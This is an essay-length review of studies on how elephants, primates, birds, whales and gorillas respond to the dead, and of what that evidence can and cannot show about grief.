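A recording is a better way to test whether elephants remember a particular individual, because it preserves the voice. In research published in 2000, McComb and colleagues used a loudspeaker to play contact calls to elephant families at Amboseli. Elephants use these low rumbles to keep in touch when they are apart, and relatives often answer. The website Strange Animals reports that some of the calls came from elephants that had died or left the population. One was from a dead female, and when her family heard it they called back and approached the loudspeaker.

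This involved only one dead elephant and her family, but a single case can be enough to show that an ability exists. If the family responded this way because the voice was hers, they must have recognised it and remembered it since her death. The main alternative, that they would have answered any elephant, seems unlikely. CMS (2023), a workshop document from the Convention on Migratory Species, cites McComb's playbacks among the evidence that elephants recognise many individuals, inside and outside their families, and respond to them appropriately.

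The playback is much weaker evidence of grief. A family also calls back and walks towards the sound when a living relative calls from behind some trees. The family that heard the recording may have missed the dead female terribly, or they may not have thought about her for months until they heard her. Similarly, a man who hears his late wife's voice on an old answering machine may start to reply before he remembers that she is dead, and someone watching him would learn little about his grief from the reply.

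We also don't know whether the family understood that she was dead. Their search for her might suggest that they didn't, but a familiar call may prompt an answer more or less automatically, whatever the listener knows.

A useful control would be to play the voice of a living relative who has been away for just as long. If the family responded the same way to both voices, they would be reacting to a familiar voice after a long absence. If they searched for longer or stayed agitated after hearing the dead female, her death would seem to matter in some way. The comparison would need several families, because one may be noisier or more excitable than another.

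### Chimpanzees and the faces in skulls

Research on chimpanzees suggests that an animal can be drawn to the skulls of its own species without any understanding of what bones are, so elephants' interest in bones might or might not come from such understanding.

Gonçalves and colleagues worked with seven adult chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, none of which had ever encountered a skull. Each chimpanzee sipped juice in front of a screen while an eye tracker recorded where it looked. The screen showed four images at once for six seconds, with a chimpanzee, a cat, a dog and a rat each in one corner. In each trial, all four images were faces, skulls or skull-shaped stones. Unlike the Amboseli team, the researchers could match the images for size and brightness.

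The table shows the average number of seconds the chimpanzees spent looking at each image when it faced forward.

| Type of image | Chimpanzee | Cat | Dog | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.17 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Skulls | 1.56 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Skull-shaped stones | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The chimpanzees looked at a chimpanzee skull for about twice as long as at any other skull, and size could not explain the difference. For the stones, only the difference between chimpanzee and dog was statistically significant.

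The preference depended on the angle of the skulls, however. When the skulls were turned partly to one side, the chimpanzees looked at the cat skull for almost as long as the chimpanzee skull (0.97 seconds against 1.04). In full profile, they looked longest at the rat skull, at 1.08 seconds against 0.77 for the chimpanzee skull. A rat has a large gap between its front and back teeth, which the researchers thought might attract attention or look like an open mouth. When they covered the gap, the chimpanzees no longer looked longest at the rat skull.

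Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were responding to the skulls as poor-quality faces. Chimpanzees, like humans, have brain regions specialised for detecting faces, and a skull seen from the front still has two eye sockets, a nose opening and a row of teeth in roughly the right places. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets for much the same reason. The resemblance to a face explains why the preference faded in profile, where a skull looks less like one. A chimpanzee that recognised a skull as the remains of another chimpanzee should have been interested in it from any side.

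In a further test, the researchers showed only the chimpanzee skulls. The chimpanzees looked at the teeth for 1.10 seconds and at the eye sockets and the nose for about 0.6 seconds each. The researchers compare this with the elephants' interest in ivory. Tusks are also teeth, and in both species teeth survive death almost unchanged.

The comparison has limits. Elephants see less well than chimpanzees, and at Amboseli they explored the remains mainly by smell and touch. A mechanism for detecting faces by sight therefore probably can't explain what they did, though a similar one based on touch might. The chimpanzees saw only pictures, for a few seconds each, and glancing at a picture is a much smaller response than walking 25 metres to a skull and stroking it. The study does establish that an animal's interest in the remains of its own kind need not involve any idea of death, since these chimpanzees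 had never had the chance to learn what a skull was.

In an older series of experiments, the psychologist Donald Hebb showed 30 captive chimpanzees several objects that he expected to frighten them, including a young chimpanzee's skull with a movable jaw, a chimpanzee death mask and the body of an infant. Most of the responses showed fear rather than curiosity. Hebb thought the objects were disturbing because they looked like a chimpanzee in some ways but lacked its normal features or movement. An animal may therefore react strongly to a corpse because the corpse is strange, even if the animal never knew the dead individual.

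### Scrub jays and the danger that killed the other bird

*Researchers find scrub jays congregate over dead* (Yirka, 2012) reports an experiment on the western scrub jay, a North American bird in the crow family. Iglesias, McElreath and Patricelli, then at the University of California, Davis, left objects where the jays would find them, including in back gardens. The objects were dead jays lying flat, stuffed jays mounted upright as if alive, stuffed great horned owls (which prey on jays), and unfamiliar items such as pieces of wood.

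A jay that found a dead jay called loudly, and others flew in and joined the calling. The researchers counted hundreds of these long-range calls. Jays gathered around the stuffed owl in much the same way, but not around the unfamiliar objects. The jays treated the upright stuffed jay as a living intruder and tried to drive it off.

Afterwards the jays fed less in places where they had found a dead jay or an owl. The effect lasted at least a day but was gone after two. The upright jay and the unfamiliar objects had no effect on feeding.

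Although the title of the paper calls these gatherings "funerals", the researchers do not think the jays were mourning. A dead jay means that something nearby kills jays. A bird that sees the body can learn this without watching the death, and its calls warn others. The jays' similar response to the owl strongly supports this explanation, since nobody would expect a jay to grieve for an owl. There is also no reason to think the jays had lost a companion, because the researchers had brought the bodies.

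The upright jay shows that the birds were responding to more than the sight of jay feathers. But they could have followed a simple rule, such as treating a jay lying motionless on the ground as a sign of danger, without understanding that the jay could never get up again. The experiment could not show whether the birds had that understanding or only followed a rule. Testing them with a jay that was lying still but breathing might help.

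The jays also illustrate a difficulty with Barbara King's definition of grief, which requires a change in the survivor's normal routine. The jays changed their routine for a whole day, but apparently out of caution. King's other condition, that the animals chose each other's company, keeps the jays from counting as grieving. Researchers should consider caution as an explanation when a mammal eats less after a companion dies, particularly if a predator killed the companion and may still be around.

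In 2026 Jacob Dembitzer and Dror Ben-Ami proposed that gatherings at bodies spread information about danger in many species, including elephants (reported in Apelblat 2026, *The animals that can't let go*). The idea fits the jays very well, but it fits the bones at Amboseli less well. Elephants can learn little about current dangers from a clean, dry skull, and those that sniff it and gently roll it with their feet don't look alarmed.

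### What a test for loss would need

These experiments show what animals notice, whom they recognise and when they become cautious. None has tested whether an animal feels the loss of a companion. Most could not have, because the chimpanzees had no connection to the skulls on the screen and the jays probably had none to the bodies. Only the experiments with the matriarchs' skulls and the recorded calls involved individuals the elephants had lost, and in those the researchers measured short-term interest in a bone or a sound.

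A better experiment would compare survivors that had been close to the dead animal with others that had known her only slightly. It would need records of how each one ate, slept and moved before the death, and would have to follow them for weeks afterwards, since a response that ends when the loudspeaker is switched off could be simple recognition. Researchers might also play the dead animal's calls to relatives that had examined the body and to relatives that were elsewhere when she died. If those that had examined the body stopped searching for the voice sooner, they might have learned from the body that she was not coming back. That would be evidence about their concept of death, though not necessarily about their feelings.

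Experiments that might provoke grief are also harder to justify ethically the more likely it is that elephants grieve. Nobody should kill an elephant to see how her family reacts, and even playing a dead mother's voice to her calf could be cruel if the calf is grieving.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying deaths that happen anyway. For example, *Grief-like distress responses in horses after the death of a conspecific* (Ricci-Bonot, Wilson and Uccheddu, 2025) used an online survey to collect reports on 325 horses that had lost a companion. Researchers cannot control which animal dies or when in such studies, but they can follow the survivors for much longer than an elephant spends examining a skull in an experiment.

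## What a death does to the survivors over months and years

If an elephant is still eating less or keeping to herself six weeks after a death, curiosity about the body can no longer explain her behaviour. If a close companion of the dead elephant also changes more than a herd member who lived through the same drought or attack, the difference is probably due partly to the companion's relationship with the dead elephant.

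When an elephant dies, its close companions may lose more than company. Eleanor's calf, for example, also lost her supply of milk, and other survivors may lose protection or a guide to distant water.

Researchers need records from before the death and a consistent way to score behaviour, such as following one elephant for half an hour and noting every friendly touch, push or chase. *Macaque mothers' responses to the deaths of their infants* (2025) lists social isolation among the common signs of grief in people, so the time a survivor spends alone is worth recording too. Many researchers also measure stress hormones.

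### What glucocorticoids measure

Glucocorticoids are hormones, such as cortisol, that the adrenal glands release under stress. Elephants excrete the breakdown products of these hormones in their dung, so researchers can study a wild elephant's stress hormones without touching it. They wait until the elephant has moved away, take dung from the middle of the pile, freeze it and measure the breakdown products in a laboratory.

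Arlet and Isbell (2009) explain that glucocorticoids release the body's stored energy, which helps an animal react quickly to a predator. They mention rabbits whose levels rose when they smelled a fox. Pleasant events can also raise glucocorticoid levels. Glaeser, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of physiological changes and social life events on adrenal glucocorticoid activity*, list birth, excitement and mating among the causes, alongside fear and pain. The two females that gave birth during their study of zoo elephants both had their highest cortisol levels while nursing, probably because producing milk and raising a calf take a lot of energy.

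Glucocorticoid levels reflect arousal and the body's demand for energy. A high level after a death could come from grief, but also from hunger, fear or a long walk to find food. A normal level doesn't rule out grief either, since prolonged stress can eventually make the adrenal glands less active. Hormone levels are useful evidence of grief only when a study's design accounts for the other causes.

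### Orphaned females in Samburu

A severe drought in 2009 and several years of ivory poaching killed many adult female elephants in Samburu. Some families lost several members and others lost none, so researchers could compare them.

Goldenberg and Wittemyer (2018), in *Orphaning and natal group dispersal are associated with social costs*, followed 39 orphaned females and 27 whose mothers were alive, all aged 6 to 17 and without calves. They watched the animals feeding for 270 hours and slightly fewer of them resting for 52 hours.

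Other elephants were more aggressive towards orphans than towards non-orphans during both feeding and rest. The aggression was infrequent. A typical orphan received about one push, chase or similar act every 100 minutes, while a typical non-orphan received almost none. Orphans had about as much friendly contact with other elephants as non-orphans had with elephants other than their mothers. However, mothers provided about 13% of a non-orphan's friendly contact during feeding and 24% during rest, and orphans did not make up for this with other elephants.

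Seven of 35 orphans left their families to live with other elephants, while none of the 30 non-orphans did. This difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, but models of this type are unreliable when one group has no cases. If being an orphan made no difference, the chance that all seven leavers would be orphans is about 1%. This assumes that the orphans left independently of one another, but those from the same family may not have. Orphans from small families were more likely to leave, and the orphans that left received more aggression while feeding than the orphans that stayed.

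Losing a mother clearly makes a young female's life harder, but loss of protection and low rank could explain all of these results, whether or not she misses her mother. Rank among female elephants depends largely on age, and a young female without her mother probably has nobody to deter older females from pushing her away from good food. *Orphaned female elephant social bonds reflect lack of access to mature adults* (Goldenberg and Wittemyer, 2017) adds that orphans tend to bond with animals that are not dominant, and may have less access to food and water as a result.

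Hunger for milk is a less likely explanation, because calves in Samburu stop nursing at about four and these females were all older. But the researchers observed them only after the deaths, so they could not show how any particular orphan had changed.

### Hormones years after a mother's death

In *Social support correlates with glucocorticoid concentrations in wild African elephant orphans* (2022), Parker, Brown and colleagues looked for lasting stress in the same population. Over 13 months they analysed 496 dung samples from 25 orphaned females and 12 non-orphans. They expected the orphans to have higher stress hormone levels but found no clear difference. The estimated effect of being an orphan was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.36.

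The orphans had lost their mothers five and a half years earlier on average, and the most recent loss was about 21 months earlier. The study therefore provides evidence against a large, permanent rise in stress hormones, but not against a rise in the first weeks or months. Parker and her co-authors note that wild chimpanzee orphans show a temporary rise, and they recommend sampling elephants immediately after a mother's death.

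The sample also included only surviving orphans. Parker, Webb and colleagues found that orphans are more likely to die than non-orphans (*Poaching of African elephants indirectly decreases population growth through lowered orphan survival*, 2021). If the most stressed orphans died first, those still alive years later would look healthier than orphans in general.

Females with more elephants of about their own age in the family had lower hormone levels, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard-deviation increase in the number of age mates. Age mates may comfort an orphan, or families with many young elephants may be doing well for other reasons. The number of adult females had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Food had about three times as large an effect as age mates. Hormone levels fell when satellite images showed greener vegetation and rose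 when the vegetation was patchy.

Five orphans that had left their families had lower hormone levels than the other females, although they probably had the hardest lives. Parker and colleagues suggest that long-term stress had worn down their hormone response, as it sometimes does in people. This is possible, but the estimate comes from only five elephants, and its 95% interval almost reaches zero. If both high and low levels can indicate distress, the hormone is also harder to use as evidence, because researchers need some other sign of distress to tell what a low level means.

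A newer study in Zambia, *Orphaned Elephants Exhibit Higher Thyroid Hormone Concentrations Compared to Controls* (Chusyd, Brown and colleagues, 2023), compared 20 rescued orphans with wild elephants of similar age, 58 sampled early in the dry season and 22 late in it. The orphans had more thyroid hormone, which helps regulate how fast the body uses energy. The full paper, *Fecal glucocorticoid metabolite and T3 profiles of orphaned elephants* (Chusyd, Brown and colleagues, 2025), reports that glucocorticoids differed too. But rescue also changes an elephant's diet, surroundings and contact with people, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of losing a mother from those of living in human care.

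### Elephants that survived culls

In the early 1980s and again in the 1990s, managers moved young elephants from Kruger National Park to Pilanesberg National Park, both in South Africa. Culls at Kruger had killed all of their older relatives. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* (Shannon, Slotow and colleagues, 2013) compared the Pilanesberg population with the much less disturbed one at Amboseli.

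The researchers parked 100 metres from a family and played a female elephant's contact call through a loudspeaker. They did this 165 times at Amboseli and 109 times at Pilanesberg. They recorded whether the adult females and their young bunched together, as elephants do when they feel threatened.

In one experiment, the calls came from females that the family met often, females it met less often, and strangers from the other park. Amboseli families bunched most often for the strangers, while Pilanesberg families responded much the same way to all three groups. In the other experiment, the researchers altered strangers' calls to make each caller sound 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old. Older females are usually dominant, so an older stranger is a bigger threat. At Amboseli, the odds of bunching were about 14 times as high for a 55-year-old caller as for a 15-year-old. At Pilanesberg, the caller's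 apparent age made no difference.

The Pilanesberg elephants bunched about as often overall, but not in response to the right callers, so they were not just more relaxed about strangers. *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants*, which describes similar tests with recordings of one or three roaring lions, reports that the disrupted population was also worse at judging danger from predators.

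The young elephants had been through a terrifying event and a move to an unfamiliar place, and had then grown up without older females to learn from. Shannon and colleagues think both trauma and the lack of older elephants may have contributed, but say their results cannot separate the two. Pilanesberg's matriarchs were also younger than many at Amboseli, but the results held when the researchers left out Amboseli's oldest matriarchs. A larger problem is that the study had only one disrupted population, so any other difference between the two parks could have affected the results.

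The behaviour of young males suggests that losing elders matters a great deal. Males orphaned by culling killed 107 rhinoceroses in two South African reserves over ten years. Slotow and others reported in 2000 that the killing at Pilanesberg stopped after managers brought in older bulls, which could keep the younger males in check even though they could not undo the trauma of the cull.

*Knowledge transmission, culture and the consequences of social disruption in wild elephants* (2025) also reports that some savannah elephant families became less cohesive when their matriarch died naturally, although poaching, culling and severe drought had much larger effects. The loss of a leader can explain this change, but fear of killers can't, because nobody killed the matriarch. An elephant that never learned whom to fear would do badly in Shannon's tests even if she no longer missed her relatives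 or never had.

### Baboons that lost a relative to a predator

To rule out fear, researchers need survivors that faced the same danger but lost no one close to them. The review *On the nature of grief* (2026) describes how Anne Engh and colleagues found such a comparison among wild chacma baboons in Botswana, where lions and leopards were the main cause of adult deaths. Over 16 months, predators killed or probably killed 23 baboons. Engh's team measured glucocorticoids in the dung of 22 females that had lost a mother, a maternal sibling or an offspring.

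The bereaved females' levels were significantly higher in the month after the death than in the month before. Similar females that had not lost a relative showed no such rise. Many of them had also seen the attacks, so seeing an attack was not enough to cause the rise.

This is stronger evidence of grief than the elephant studies provide. The researchers had measurements from before the deaths, compared the bereaved females with suitable controls, and found that the response depended on the relationship. Hunger for milk is an unlikely cause, since an adult female does not rely on her sister or offspring for food.

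However, relatives tend to stay close together, so the bereaved females may have been nearer to the predator when it struck. Female baboons also support their relatives in disputes, and one that loses an ally may have reason to worry about her rank. Engh, Beehner and colleagues showed that an unstable hierarchy among females is itself stressful for baboons (*Female hierarchy instability, male immigration and infanticide increase glucocorticoid levels*, 2006). To separate grief from worry about rank, researchers could check whether a female's stress hormones rose as much when she lost a low-ranking relative who could rarely help her.

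The bereaved females also groomed more often and with more partners after the death. Engh's team thought they were coping with the loss by strengthening other relationships. But grooming may not be as calming as this suggests. In *More allogrooming is followed by higher physiological stress in wild female baboons*, researchers recorded the grooming of ten females in South Africa with motion sensors and found that stress hormone levels were higher a few days after more grooming. A bereaved female may groom others because she needs new allies, whether or not it makes her feel better.

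### Deaths in zoo herds

Zoo elephants are easier to follow before and after a death. *Personality and behavioral changes in Asian elephants* describes a herd at Chester Zoo in England that Rutherford and Murray were already studying when several of its members died. They watched eight elephants during the winter of 2017–18. A calf named Anjan was born in May 2018. In September a central adult female named Sithami died suddenly, and the researchers observed the survivors for a few weeks. In late October two calves, Nandita and Aayu, died of a herpes virus, and they then watched the remaining elephants for another two and a half weeks.

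| Average share of time spent alone | Before the deaths | After Sithami's death | After the calves' deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 49.2% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
| Calves | 14.0% | 25.0% | 28.8% |

The adults seem to have become more solitary after Sithami died and more sociable after the calves died, but the averages do not cover the same elephants each time. Sithami spent much of her time with her calf, Aayu, so she was probably alone less than most adults, and leaving her out would raise the average time alone even if no other elephant changed. For example, if she had been alone 25% of the time, the other four adults would already have averaged about 55% before she died. The calves' averages have the same problem, because the group gained Anjan and later lost two others.

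Changes in individual elephants are more informative. Maya, the oldest female, spent about twice as much time alone after Sithami's death. Aayu, who was eighteen months old when his mother died, also spent far more time alone and played less. He tried to suckle from his grandmother and his older sister, but they pushed him away. He died seven weeks after his mother.

Aayu's withdrawal looks like grief and may have been, but he had also lost his main source of milk, and the virus that later killed him could already have made him unwell. Illness is probably not the whole explanation, because this virus often kills quickly and the observations ended two weeks before he died.

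The researchers also rated each elephant's personality using a short questionnaire designed for people. They expected emotional stability to fall after a death. Aayu's score fell, but Thi's rose from 4.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale over the study. Thi, Sithami's mother, had just given birth to Anjan, and caring for him may have affected her more than losing an adult daughter. The raters presumably knew which elephants had died, which could have influenced their scores. The study had no comparison herd that went through a birth and a change of season without any deaths.

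Glaeser and colleagues made a rare comparison of deaths with departures, using weekly blood or urine samples from female Asian elephants at two American zoos. They followed some of the elephants for decades. For each death, they compared a female's cortisol in the month before with that in the weeks after. They did the same when a herdmate moved to another zoo, and used a longer period when a new elephant arrived.

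Over the whole period after each event, cortisol changed significantly in 4 of the 15 cases in which a female experienced a herdmate's death and in 5 of the 17 in which a herdmate moved in or out, almost the same proportion. When the researchers divided the following weeks into shorter periods, the count rose to 7 for deaths and stayed at 5 for moves, so death appears to have more effect only when the weeks are divided this way. Eleven of the 17 moves were arrivals. Cortisol changed in two of the six departures, but six cases are far too few to compare with deaths.

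The direction of the changes makes cortisol even harder to treat as a simple measure of grief. One mother's cortisol fell for two weeks after her young calf died. When her 14-year-old son moved to another zoo, her cortisol nearly doubled and an unrelated female's rose almost sixfold. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that the mother's levels fell after the calf's death because raising it had been demanding. She may have been miserable even though her cortisol fell.

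### A study that would separate the causes

A better study would compare close and distant companions both after an elephant dies and after one leaves alive. The table gives invented figures for how much less the remaining elephants eat in the following month.

| Survivor | After a death | After a living companion leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Close companion | 20% less | 12% less |
| Distant companion | 5% less | 4% less |

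The gap between close and distant companions would be 15 percentage points after a death and 8 after a departure. The 8-point gap after a departure would suggest that elephants respond to a companion's absence even when nobody has died. The additional 7 points after a death would suggest that something about the death itself matters, such as seeing the body or the events that caused the death. If the two gaps were equal, the elephants might be responding only to the companion's absence. They could still be grieving, since a person can grieve for someone who has moved away for good.

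The researchers would have to choose the cases carefully:

- **Hunger:** They would study weaned animals and adults, and record what each one ate and how much food was available.
- **Leadership and rank:** They would include deaths of low-ranking companions that led and protected nobody, and check whether the survivor's own rank changed.
- **Fear:** They would compare deaths from illness with violent ones, and record who was near the attack.
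- **Relocation:** They would include only survivors that stayed where they were.

Researchers could also compare survivors that had time with the body with survivors that did not. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (2026) mentions captive Barbary macaque mothers that were silent while they carried their dead infants but called for a long time once the bodies were gone. Those mothers seem to have been reacting to separation more than to death. Survivors that understood the death should respond in some way even while they still have the body.

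The hardest part would be getting measurements from before a death that nobody can predict. Researchers could collect and freeze dung from a whole population every two weeks, then analyse the samples from the relevant elephants after one dies. They would score behaviour from video without knowing which elephants were bereaved. They would also need many deaths, because even a hundred dung samples taken after one matriarch's death are evidence about only one death. No single herd is likely to provide enough cases, so several field sites and zoos would have to use the same methods for years.

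## Reports from whales, primates, pets and other mammals

Elephants seldom die where researchers can watch, so nobody has enough cases to compare explanations statistically. Primatologists have many more cases, because a female monkey or ape whose infant dies will sometimes carry the body for days, which observers easily notice.

### Monkeys and apes that carry dead infants

*Why do some primate mothers carry their infant's corpse?* (Fernández-Fueyo, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2021) collects 409 published accounts of how mothers in 50 primate species responded to an infant's death. Mothers in about 80% of the species carried the body. Great apes and Old World monkeys, the group that includes baboons and macaques, carried bodies longest. Younger mothers were more likely to carry the body, as were mothers whose infants had died of illness rather than violence. Mothers carried very young infants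 longest, and carrying times fell steeply as the infant's age at death approached half the weaning age.

Published accounts tend to favour striking cases. Studies that follow one population for years are a useful check on this bias, because the observers also know about the dead infants that nobody carried.

| Population | Dead infants that received attention | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Vervet monkeys, South Africa | 14.4% (carried) | 1 to 3 days |
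| Japanese macaques, Takasakiyama | 15% (carried) | 1 to 3 days |
| Guinea baboons | 34% (carried, guarded, groomed, dragged or eaten) | Under 1 day to 5 days |

The first two rows come from *Reactions to infant death by wild vervet monkeys* and the third from *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons*. In all three populations, observers saw no response to most of the infants that died. Some of the bodies may have been missing. The Guinea baboon infants that received no attention were much older on average than those that did, and predators or scavengers may have taken them.

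Very long carries of dead infants are unusual, even among published cases. The vervet paper cites a review of 110 primate cases in which only nine lasted 14 days or more, although Popular Science's *How animals react to death* reports that some chimpanzees have carried an infant for more than 100 days. One vervet mother carried her dead infant for at least two weeks, and another ate part of hers.

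### Four explanations for carrying

*Dead-infant carrying by chimpanzee mothers in the Budongo Forest* describes several of the main explanations for this behaviour. According to the unawareness hypothesis, a mother cannot tell a dead infant from one that is temporarily unresponsive, so she keeps caring for it. Evolution could favour this continued care, since abandoning a living infant is a much worse mistake than carrying a dead one for a day.

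But mothers often handle a dead infant in ways they would not handle a live one, such as dragging it by an arm or carrying it in the mouth. Porter, Eckardt and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral responses around conspecific corpses in adult eastern gorillas (Gorilla beringei spp.)*, mention a capuchin monkey that let her dead infant go completely underwater while she drank. Alecia Carter, who worked on the 2021 compilation, told Popular Science that mothers start to treat the corpse differently rather quickly. These changes in handling are good evidence that mothers notice a difference, though a mother could notice that her infant has gone limp without knowing that it will never recover.

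The climate hypothesis is that dry weather that is very hot or very cold mummifies the body, so a mother can carry it for longer. This probably helps explain the longest cases, because a mother can't carry a body that has fallen apart. It doesn't explain why she picks the body up, and most carries are too short for mummification to matter.

A third explanation is that hormones released at birth, such as oxytocin, promote maternal care, so a mother who loses a newborn should be especially likely to carry it. The long carrying times for very young infants in the 2021 compilation fit this. However, a young female vervet carried her dead sibling, and Porter and colleagues cite a gelada that had never given birth but carried a dead infant from another group. Hormones from a recent birth cannot explain either case.

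The fourth explanation is that a mother's attachment to her infant continues after the infant dies. *Baboon thanatology* describes a mother that groomed her dead nine-month-old, kept it away from other baboons and was agitated for several days. Another baboon did not carry the foetus she miscarried at about eight weeks. Attachment would explain the difference, but so would the fact that an eight-week foetus hardly resembles an infant.

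A preprint from early 2026 analysed 83 published cases in chimpanzees and bonobos. *Bereaved Chimp Mothers Continue To Carry Their Dead Infants* (Taub, 2026) explains that mothers carried the bodies of older infants for longer than those of newborns, the opposite of what the hormonal explanation predicts. Carrying also lasted longer in groups where females went longer between births, and so probably invested more in each infant. These results may be compatible with the 2021 compilation despite the apparent conflict, because chimpanzees usually nurse for four or five years, so a one-year-old is older than a newborn but still far below half the age of weaning.

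The preprint attributes mothers' carrying of dead infants to maternal habit rather than mourning. This contrast is too sharp. A mother whose bond with her infant is so strong that she cannot stop caring for it may also be very distressed, and both habit and grief should be stronger the longer she has cared for it. The data are more relevant to whether she understands death than to what she feels.

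The effect of violent deaths is also ambiguous. After an attack, a mother may find it easier to recognise that her infant is dead. Or, as suggested in the preprint, she may drop the body because the male that killed the infant could attack again.

In *Why chimpanzees carry dead infants* (2020), Lonsdorf, Wilson and colleagues tested the explanations on 33 cases from Gombe in Tanzania. Half of the carries lasted less than two days, and none of the explanations predicted how long a mother would continue. A sample of 33 could easily miss a moderate effect, so this is not strong evidence against any of them. Attachment still seems the best general explanation, because it can account for the extra effort and for carrying by females that have not just given birth. But it would not easily explain a case that puzzled Carter in Namibia, in which baboons carried a dead orphan they had no obvious bond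 with.

### Tahlequah and other toothed whales

In 2018 an orca named Tahlequah (J35) carried her dead newborn for 17 days and about 1,000 miles off the Pacific coast of North America. In late December 2024 observers saw her swimming with a new calf. It died around the new year, and she carried it for more than a week. According to ExplorersWeb's *Orca Mother Carries Dead Calf For Weeks*, orcas often carry a dead calf for only about a day. Tahlequah therefore seems to have carried her calves for an unusually long time, but the second episode makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

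One possible explanation is attempted rescue. A calf that seems dead may only be unconscious, and it will drown unless another whale holds it at the surface. Baleines en direct's *Epimeletic behaviour* suggests that such a rescue can become unsuited to the situation, and gives Tahlequah as an example. This explanation is convincing for the first few hours. By the second week, a rescue response would have to be remarkably persistent, and a strong attachment seems at least as likely.

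Other toothed whales behave similarly. Vet Times describes a 2016 paper by Reggente and colleagues that reported 14 incidents in seven species, from spinner dolphins to sperm whales. In *First Report of Epimeletic and Acoustic Behavior in Mediterranean Common Bottlenose Dolphins* (2022), Pedrazzi, Giacomini and Pace describe seeing one dolphin lift a dead newborn and another push one underwater near the mouth of the Tiber. They consider it largely unknown whether such behaviour is comparable to human grief. Lauren Brandkamp of Whale and Dolphin Conservation is more confident, saying in The New York Times' *Dolphin carries dead calf in what experts call grieving at Leschenault Estuary* (2026) that animals form bonds with their young and experience "mourning and sadness" when one dies.

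However, carrying an infant does not always indicate a bond. *Infanticide in a mammal-eating killer whale population* describes an attack in which a male orca took another family's newborn by the tail. The male's mother later carried the calf by a flipper and once pushed it along in front of her, while the calf's own family followed a few hundred metres behind. Someone who arrived late could easily have mistaken her for the bereaved mother.

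### The humpback off the Gold Coast

At about eight in the morning on 17 July 2025, Andrew Mulville, a rescue boat captain, saw two humpback whales from a small boat off Australia's Gold Coast. He and the marine scientist Jan-Olaf Meynecke described the encounter in the journal *Discover Animals* in September 2026, in what they believe is the first detailed record of a humpback attending a dead calf.

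According to the paper's timings, given in Villellas (2026), *A humpback whale mother stayed beside her stillborn calf off Australia*, Mulville filmed an amniotic membrane floating at the surface at about 8:30, and by 8:45 a small calf was lying still on the seabed. The larger whale, presumably the mother, touched the calf with her head and flipper. She kept returning to it, staying eye to eye for at least a minute at a time, while the second whale circled slowly nearby. The observers left at 10:00.

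The calf appears in only 12 minutes of underwater footage, and the observers left at most an hour and a quarter after it appeared on the seabed. CP24's *‘Really sad’: Humpback whale documented apparently grieving stillborn calf* (2026) nevertheless quotes the researchers as saying that the mother stayed for "several hours and possibly even days". *Observation of Mother and Escort Behaviour toward a stillborn calf*, a conference abstract by Torre-Williams and Mulville (2026), describes 45 minutes of touching, vocalising and returning to the body, and states more definitely that the mother and escort interrupted their migration and stayed for multiple days. A stay that long would be much stronger evidence than the footage, but its strength depends on how the observers knew that they were seeing the same two whales each day.

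The mother also still had part of the placenta inside her when Mulville filmed her. Like Tonie, the elephant that Joyce Poole found beside her dead newborn, she may have stayed in one place partly because she was recovering from giving birth.

The mother humpback never tried to lift her calf. Meynecke and Mulville suggest three possible reasons. Baleen whales, which filter their food, may respond differently from toothed whales such as orcas. The calf may have been hard to lift from the seabed. Or the mother may have recognised that it was not responding. Several news reports emphasised this last explanation, and Nautilus' *Humpback Whales Grieve for Lost Offspring, Video Evidence Shows* (2026) presented the lack of lifting as a sign that she knew something was wrong.

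When an orca lifts her dead calf, people take it as a sign of grief, and when a humpback doesn't lift hers, they take that as a sign that she knows it is dead. An interpretation that fits both observations gets little support from either. The difference could be due to the calf's position in the water, since newborn humpbacks have too little blubber to float, while newborn toothed whales, such as orcas, usually stay at the surface.

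The escort's behaviour is even harder to interpret. Torre-Williams and Mulville identify it as a male, and male humpbacks often accompany females in the hope of mating. *Tending the sick* describes an earlier case near Hawaii in which a male humpback stayed with a dead male for over four hours. He held the body with his flippers and displayed his penis, and the researchers who reported it thought his behaviour was mainly sexual.

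Humpbacks will also touch the dead of another species. In *New Publication on interspecies postmortem attentive behavior (iPAB) in humpback whales*, Frediani describes two adults gently touching a dead gray whale calf with their flippers, tails and heads. In Hakai Magazine's *What Were Two Humpback Whales Doing with a Dead Gray Whale Calf?*, the researcher Bearzi says the account shows only humpbacks inspecting a dead calf. The Gold Coast mother had a much more obvious reason to care about the body, but gentle touching alone cannot show that she cared.

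### Gorillas with companions and a stranger

Gorillas provide a better test of whether a relationship matters, because Porter and colleagues could compare responses to the bodies of two well-known group members with responses to the body of an outsider. Titus, the dominant male of a mountain gorilla group in Rwanda, died in 2009 at 35. Tuck, the group's dominant female, died a year later at 38. In 2016, a group of Grauer's gorillas in the Democratic Republic of Congo found the body of an adult male from outside their group.

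The researchers expected more gorillas to take an interest in the two group members than in the stranger, since gorillas normally avoid or fight outside males, but the responses to all three were very similar. Seventeen of the 21 Grauer's gorillas gathered around the stranger. They stared at him, sniffed him, licked him and groomed him. They also poked him and then licked their fingers. Their dominant male beat his chest, hit the body and pushed it down a slope. Genetic tests found no parent or offspring of the stranger in the group, and more closely related gorillas did not interact with him more.

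In the two Rwandan cases, the animals that spent the most time with the body had been close to the dead gorilla. Tuck's young son Segasira lay on her body, groomed it, tried to move her head and briefly tried to suckle. He was already weaned, so he is less likely than Eleanor's calf to have gone to his mother's body for milk. The researchers suggest he was seeking comfort.

Titus's most constant companion was Ihumure, a young male that was not his son. Ihumure's mother had left the group six months earlier, and he had shared Titus's nest since then. He slept beside the body on the night after Titus died. But Ihumure was badly wounded and died two days after Titus, so he may have stayed partly because he was too weak to do much else.

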